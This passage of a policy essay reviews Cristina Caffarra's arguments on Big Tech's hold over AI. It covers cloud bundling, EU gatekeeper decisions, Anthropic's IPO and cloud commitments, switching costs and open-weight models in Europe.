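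Thibault Schrepel proposes a different test in *A Framework for Assessing the Competitiveness of AI Partnerships*, published in Network Law Review and based on work with Alex Pentland. A partnership is likely to help competition if it leads to continuing improvements in the model, for instance by giving the lab unique data or attracting developers whose applications bring in more users. It is more likely to do harm if it only adds to the lab's reputation or reach. Schrepel notes that being on Apple's devices did not make GPT-4 much better.

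This is almost the reverse of Caffarra's view, because the ecosystem she sees as a weapon can count in a deal's favour. It also gives an odd result for Mistral, whose listing on Microsoft's cloud did little for the quality of its models but gave a small lab a way to reach customers. A better model doesn't settle whether a deal is good either, if the contract that improved it also keeps it from rivals.

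In the OpenAI case, the CMA already had a conventional theory, that Microsoft might restrict rival cloud providers' and software companies' access to OpenAI's models. Authorities therefore did not need a new one. Caffarra's theory would have made more difference in the Inflection case, where there was no important input to withhold. Yet the hiring did not let Microsoft occupy the field. Inflection's founders went to work on Copilot, which remained far behind ChatGPT, though Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI.

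Caffarra accepted that her approach might be "exceptionalism", but thought Big Tech deserved different treatment "given its past form". A record of abuse is a fair reason to examine a company's next deal more closely, but a weaker basis for a rule. Such a rule would be stricter on Google's data centres than on equally large ones built by xAI, and might not cover Nvidia, which has the strongest position in the stack. A rule based on control of scarce inputs would be easier to defend. Her 2020 proposal, under which a dominant platform could get a deal approved by proving its benefits, was also clearer about what the company would have to show.

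Caffarra found support in the work of the economist Cecilia Rikap, who argues that Microsoft, Google and Amazon "plan the whole AI knowledge and innovation network". In the passages Caffarra quotes, Rikap says that young companies build their systems to run entirely on the three giants' clouds. The giants can then influence the young companies' technical choices, which "sterilizes their role as real challengers". The idea of weaponising a network comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who used it to explain how states coerce one another.

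Caffarra warns that the giant gets to a new field first, while Rikap warns that hundreds of start-ups may get there, but along paths that suit their cloud provider. Merger control is nearly useless against the danger Rikap describes, because the cloud company doesn't need to buy anything. The British decisions only partly support Rikap. They show influence over some technical choices, which is much less than planning the whole network. Anthropic had agreed to use and help develop Amazon's chips, but Mistral got its computing from several clouds, and the CMA found that OpenAI decided for itself what research to pursue.

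### "Small ball"

A year later Caffarra had lost hope in the tools she had been trying to improve. The title of Caffarra (2025), *For Digital Competition, Antitrust and Regulation are ‘Small Ball’*, uses a baseball term for playing for small gains. She wrote that antitrust could in principle prevent the capture of markets, but "in practice it can’t and it didn’t and it won’t".

Her evidence was 15 years of European cases, many of which she had taken part in. They had ended in fines, narrow changes of conduct or settlements, and in her view none had created serious competition. She also said that the fines were often no more than a day's revenue, and that companies had paid only a small part of them while appeals went on. The €500 million fine on Apple in April 2025 was about half a day's revenue. The €2.95 billion fine on Google that September was three to four days' revenue, which is still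 not much of a deterrent.

Caffarra argued that enforcement was weak, but also that even a successful case only removes an obstacle. A challenger still needs a business model, money and customers. If an authority forced a dominant cloud company to let customers leave without charge, a European rival would still have to build data centres, and few investors would pay for them before customers had signed up. By the estimates she cites, European companies and governments were paying American suppliers at least a quarter of a trillion a year for cloud services and software, and European investors were sending their risk capital to the United States.

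This argument is persuasive about why Europe has so few large technology companies, but her concern had shifted since 2024 from a few incumbents controlling AI to Europe owning hardly any of it. OpenAI and Anthropic had plenty of capital and customers, and the problem she had started with was their dependence on the cloud companies. A successful European cloud would give them one more supplier to bargain with, but it would not bring their cloud contracts under review.

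American courts had disappointed her too. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In his remedy decision on 2 September 2025, he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying Apple and others to feature its search engine, but he banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. One reason for his restraint was that chatbots were starting to compete with Google. He also wanted to keep Google from extending its dominance of search into generative AI, so he applied the ban on exclusive contracts to its Gemini app as well.

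Caffarra called the decision "shocking", and took it as proof that judges are too conservative to interfere with big corporations, especially when they fear harming innovation. She did not mention the part about Gemini, although it dealt with exactly the transfer of power she had warned about. (She did give private litigation some credit, for the game company Epic's victories over the app-store rules of Apple and Google.)

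She also wrote that enforcement of the DMA was in "suspended animation" because of President Trump's threats. Less than seven weeks later, on 18 November 2025, the Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers, even though they missed the law's numerical thresholds for users and revenue, as The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports. The Commission pointed to high switching costs. According to TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*, it also found that AI tools had become decisive when businesses choose a cloud, and that much of the market share arising from AI demand stayed within the two companies' ecosystems.

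These findings support her 2024 argument that AI would strengthen the companies that own the infrastructure, and the timing supports her pessimism. Citing Bloomberg, Stan (2026) reported in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* that the decision was in draft in early October and that the Commission planned to adopt it in November. The companies would then have six months to comply, so the duties would start to apply in about May 2027, more than three years after Caffarra complained that the DMA did not yet cover any cloud provider.

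Her alternative was to create demand for European suppliers. She wanted "Buy European" rules that would direct part of public spending to them, and urged private companies to do the same. She argued that with enough customers, suppliers could raise private capital and would not need subsidies. She distrusted public funding and had little faith in governments' ability to lead a recovery, which is slightly at odds with a plan that starts with government purchasing.

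Margrethe Vestager, the EU's former competition commissioner, defended the older approach. She said that Europe would never be self-sufficient in digital services. Caffarra called this a straw man, because nobody was proposing self-sufficiency. Vestager also said that sovereignty meant Europe being able to make and carry out its own decisions, including enforcing its laws against the technology giants. Caffarra called this "obtuse", because enforcement alone would not give Europe an industry. But she also complained that American software comes in "unbreakable bundles". Even a European supplier with a good product and willing customers would still need someone to break up those bundles.

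In June 2026 the Commission also addressed building infrastructure, proposing a Cloud and AI Development Act. When it first announced the plan in April 2025, it wanted to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

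## 2026: cloud bundling, independent labs and competition at the frontier

During 2026, Caffarra's main subject became Europe's dependence on American cloud companies for AI. More data centres in Europe would do little for her cause if American companies owned them, or if European businesses still had to get their AI from an American cloud. In March, in *Magical thinking won’t make Europe an AI power*, she challenged the hope, then popular with European politicians, that Europe could skip the race for giant models and use its engineers, machinery makers and factory data to build small, specialised ones. She found this promising, but objected that a specialised model still has to run on somebody's cloud. American companies would happily let Europeans build whatever they wanted, she wrote, as long as they "use our AI construction kit". This is the second step of her 2024 argument, applied to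 factories instead of travel assistants.

Her EuroStack foundation went further in an unsigned post of 9 July 2026, claiming that the top models "are only distributed on US hyperscalers' cloud", partly because of the circular deals between labs and cloud companies. A business that wants a team of AI agents will therefore tend to buy it together with other cloud products, either from a hyperscaler or from a consultancy that resells the hyperscaler's services.

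A manufacturer might keep its records with a European cloud company and want agents to read orders and plan production. If it buys the agents through Amazon, it is simplest to move the records there too, because the agents will work on them all day. To leave two years later, it would have to move the records back and rebuild every connection between the agents and its own systems.

EuroStack concedes that Europe will not build a challenger to the American frontier models, but it wants European companies to supply more of what surrounds those models. It says these companies have the technology and money to build data centres but not yet enough customers, while the hyperscalers can fill theirs with existing customers.

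### The quarrel over access

The post was a reply to a *Foreign Policy* article, *Europe Will Never Be an AI Superpower*. In the passages that EuroStack quotes, the article accuses EuroStack of a "grotesque overestimation of European capabilities" and recommends closer ties with the leading American AI companies. EuroStack answered that it had called Europe an economic superpower, never an AI one. That addresses the charge of overestimation, but not the article's prediction that EuroStack's approach would leave Europe dependent. If Europe owned its clouds but imported its best models, it would still depend on foreign suppliers for those models.

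On 11 June 2026, eight researchers and investors published *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario in which Europe loses access to frontier models in 2029 and declines into irrelevance. One day later, according to Caudron's *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, the US government cut off European access to Anthropic's latest models. In the podcast debate *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, Jahangir (2026) describes an order to restrict access for users outside the United States. Maximilian Negele, who co-wrote the scenario, thought the government had real security worries about people getting round the model's safeguards, but also wanted to teach Anthropic a lesson. The interruption was temporary, as the blogger Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2*.

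The order supports Caffarra's general warning about dependence better than the claim about bundling. It applied to the lab, so a German company would have lost the model whichever cloud it used. A European data centre would have stayed open, but it could not have run that model.

Negele proposes building more computing power in Europe, using American companies if Europeans won't do it, so that Europe can threaten to switch it off. The United States hosts 75% of the world's AI computing power and Europe 5%, according to Stan (2026). *Lagarde*, the article that gives these figures, reports the European Central Bank president's view that others can use this gap as leverage against Europe. *Europe 2031* recommends raising Europe's share to about 15% by 2031. In the same debate, Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, said reaching that share would take as much electricity as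 Germany used in 2024.

EuroStack doubts that any promise of access would survive a presidential order. That doubt is reasonable after June, when the government was willing to interrupt an American company's sales. EuroStack's suggestion that its opponents are proxies for Silicon Valley has less support. It names no funder, and Negele says the people who wrote the scenario worked in their free time and paid for it themselves.

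### Bargaining after the factory is wired up

The policy researcher Anton Leicht proposes a larger bargain that would combine Europe's factories with American models. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that allied "middle powers" and the United States would each do what they are good at, and the alliance would join the results. Leicht thinks the American side would keep its word because it needs European sites for data centres and wants a part in European industry.

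Caffarra dislikes even the term "middle power", as does Weder di Mauro (2026), who points out that Europe's economy is ten times the size of Canada's. In October, in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) called the plan "just more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". A month later, in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she argued that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which comes from having alternatives, and that a factory deeply integrated with one model no longer has alternatives.

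Suppose a machine maker gains 100 a year from the best American model and could gain 60 from another one. If the machine maker and the lab split the extra 40 equally, the machine maker keeps 80 and the lab gets 20. After two years of integration, switching would cost the machine maker the equivalent of 50 a year. Its alternative is now worth only 10, so they split the extra 90 in the next contract, which leaves the machine maker with 55 and the lab with 45. Putting more industrial data into the deal may raise the 100, and the machine maker would get half of the increase, but its alternative would not improve.

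The economist Luis Garicano agrees about the danger but disagrees about how likely it is. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, he and Saa-Requejo argue that AI models lack Facebook's hold over its users, who stay because their friends are there. A business sends text to a model and gets text back, so changing the supplier is "a configuration change". Cheap open-weight models also limit what the labs can charge. When they wrote, in spring 2026, the most used Chinese model cost $1.15 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25.

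They therefore want Europe to adopt AI quickly and protect its freedom to switch. *The smart second mover*, an earlier essay by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, proposed rules that would require standard interfaces, let companies take their data with them and forbid exclusive dealing. They cite the EU law that made banks open their systems to outside payment firms. If such rules cut the cost of switching in the example from 50 to 10, the machine maker would keep 75. As insurance, they also want a group of countries to pay for a shared open-weight model one or two tiers behind the frontier.

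EuroStack accepts the shared model but calls the rules "hopeless", given Europe's record of regulating digital companies.

How easily a business can switch probably depends on what it has bought. Garicano and Saa-Requejo are right about a program that sends a model one question at a time. Caffarra's account is more convincing for agents with permission to act in a company's purchasing, design and maintenance systems, but neither side has measured how long such a company takes to change supplier. There is some evidence that customers still shop around. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, slow by its standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth partly to users who disliked its recent models and were impressed by OpenAI's.

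### Who owns the labs, and who supplies them

In 2024 Caffarra expected the incumbents to stay dominant by owning part of whichever start-ups succeeded. Anthropic has since succeeded on a very large scale. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to publish before selling shares to the public, describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners". The seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects the majority of the board.

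Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google had the right to buy up to $10 billion of non-voting shares at the IPO price. Anthropic went public on 19 November, selling about $81 billion of shares, four and a half times what Amazon had invested over three years. It ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

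This is strong evidence against the idea that the incumbents would absorb the labs. It also weakens the part of Caffarra's 2024 case that rested on capital, because a lab that can raise this much from the public does not need a cloud company's money. It does still need the cloud company's computers, and Anthropic's ties to Amazon as a customer have grown much faster than Amazon's investment:

| | Earlier | 2026 |
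|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment in Anthropic | $8 billion (announced by late 2024) | $18 billion |
| Anthropic's commitment to Amazon's cloud | At least $4 billion (2024) | At least $110 billion, from May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Share of Anthropic's revenue from cloud companies' marketplaces | 11% (2023) | 48% (first half) |

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments to all suppliers at roughly $800 billion. Amazon's minimum is about a seventh of that, so Anthropic has not committed itself to a single supplier. But at the third quarter's rate of $16.8 billion a quarter, the commitments equal about 12 years of Anthropic's revenue. If growth stalled, Anthropic would have to renegotiate with companies that also compete with it, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell their own AI. Anthropic would still have some bargaining power, because a cloud company that has built data centres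 for a $110 billion customer can't easily replace it.

OpenAI's position is similar. Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that Microsoft would hold about 27% of the restructured company and that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft no longer has a right of first refusal, so a very large purchase commitment, rather than exclusivity, ties OpenAI to Microsoft's cloud.

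Neither lab could soon build enough computing capacity for itself. For 2026, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Their combined total was up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, though not all of it was for AI. Before its flotation, Anthropic had $131 billion in hand, enough to match Amazon's planned spending for about seven months.

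Money also doesn't buy chips straight away, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, cannot keep up with demand for its N3 production process. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite projections that AI processors will take 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 90% in 2027, up from 9% in 2025. Nvidia and the hyperscalers hold multi-year contracts that a newcomer could not quickly match. This is the best current support for Caffarra's argument about inputs, although much of the profit goes to TSMC, Nvidia and the makers of memory chips rather than to her four incumbents.

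### How tight is the bundle?

In the first half of 2026, 52% of Anthropic's revenue came from outside the cloud marketplaces, so the sales figures do not support EuroStack's claim that the top models are "only" available through American clouds. A European manufacturer can buy Claude directly from Anthropic and leave its records where they are. Anthropic will process most of the manufacturer's requests on computers it rents from hyperscalers, but the manufacturer doesn't have to become Amazon's customer.

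The trend does support EuroStack's argument. Marketplaces brought in about $7.8 billion in those six months, and their share of revenue has more than quadrupled since 2023. Buying through one is convenient for a company that already has an account and a negotiated contract with Amazon. A European cloud company can't offer an equivalent unless a lab agrees to supply it.

American clouds can also attract business without a frontier model. DeepL, a translation company in Cologne, trained its own models on European computers and ran them on European servers, then signed an agreement with Amazon's cloud. Kaltheuner told Jahangir this was a hard business decision, because Amazon was the best choice for serving customers worldwide. Procurement rules that brought DeepL more European customers would not have given it data centres in Asia.

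IPS Journal notes that Google and Microsoft also have the advantage of products that already reach millions of people. This advantage grows as models become more alike, because users then have less reason to look for a better one.

### Does scale still matter?

In 2024 Caffarra cited Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker, who argue that the AI industry's obsession with scale is misplaced and that smaller models often do a particular job just as well. This fits awkwardly with the rest of her case. If small models are good enough, the incumbents' huge data centres are less of a barrier to newcomers. Otherwise the incumbents' lead is real, and Europe will have worse models if it settles for small ones.

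Many customers evidently think the best models are worth paying more for. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while a popular Chinese alternative had a list price more than 20 times lower. Kaltheuner objects that labs heavily subsidise their prices and customers would choose more carefully if they paid the full cost. That may be true of some labs, but Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter, so it was not obviously selling at a loss.

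But scale alone is not enough. Garicano and Saa-Requejo observe that Meta and xAI have struggled to keep up with the frontier despite almost unlimited resources. Google is the only one of Caffarra's four incumbents whose own model is among the strongest. The other three have had the computing power, data and money that her 2024 essay treated as decisive, but they still trail Anthropic and OpenAI.

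Open-weight models are the closest thing to a test of how much can be done with fewer resources. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put the most powerful ones about 15% behind closed systems in performance in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Caffarra wrote in November that they had significantly narrowed the gap. A reader of Garicano's essay, who had co-written a proposal for a European public AI laboratory, thought the opposite, citing a May 2026 American government evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

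The Chinese lab Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. A month later it led the open-weight models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the model scored 81% on a test of hacking ability, compared with 33% for its predecessor, even though Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from its training. The best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones.

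For a lot of work, a few months' lag behind the newest models may not matter. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority using AI to look for fraud. Existing models can find suspicious returns, but officials must legally justify each decision and defend it on appeal, and a better model helps little with that. A software company choosing a coding agent has more reason to pay for the newest one.

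Caffarra could resolve the contradiction by arguing that scale matters less for training a useful model than for running it for millions of people. Open-weight models also need chips and data centres, and according to IPS Journal, cheaper models should benefit the cloud companies because people will use them more. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, describes one such future, in which models become interchangeable, like crude oil, but only very large companies can afford to produce them. In another, costs fall so far that models resemble off-patent medicines. The incumbents would then lose much of their hold over models, though they might keep their cloud customers.

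Open weights would also loosen the bundle, since a European cloud company can download a model and offer it without asking an American lab. Its supply would then depend on China, and Negele says that China has begun to restrict access to some of its open models. The company could keep the weights it had already downloaded but might not get the next version. That risk is a good argument for the shared model that both Garicano and EuroStack support. Another of Garicano's readers asked why Europe should spend heavily to join a business that Garicano himself expects to be unprofitable. The countries funding the shared model would have to treat the loss as an insurance premium and pay it again for every new version.
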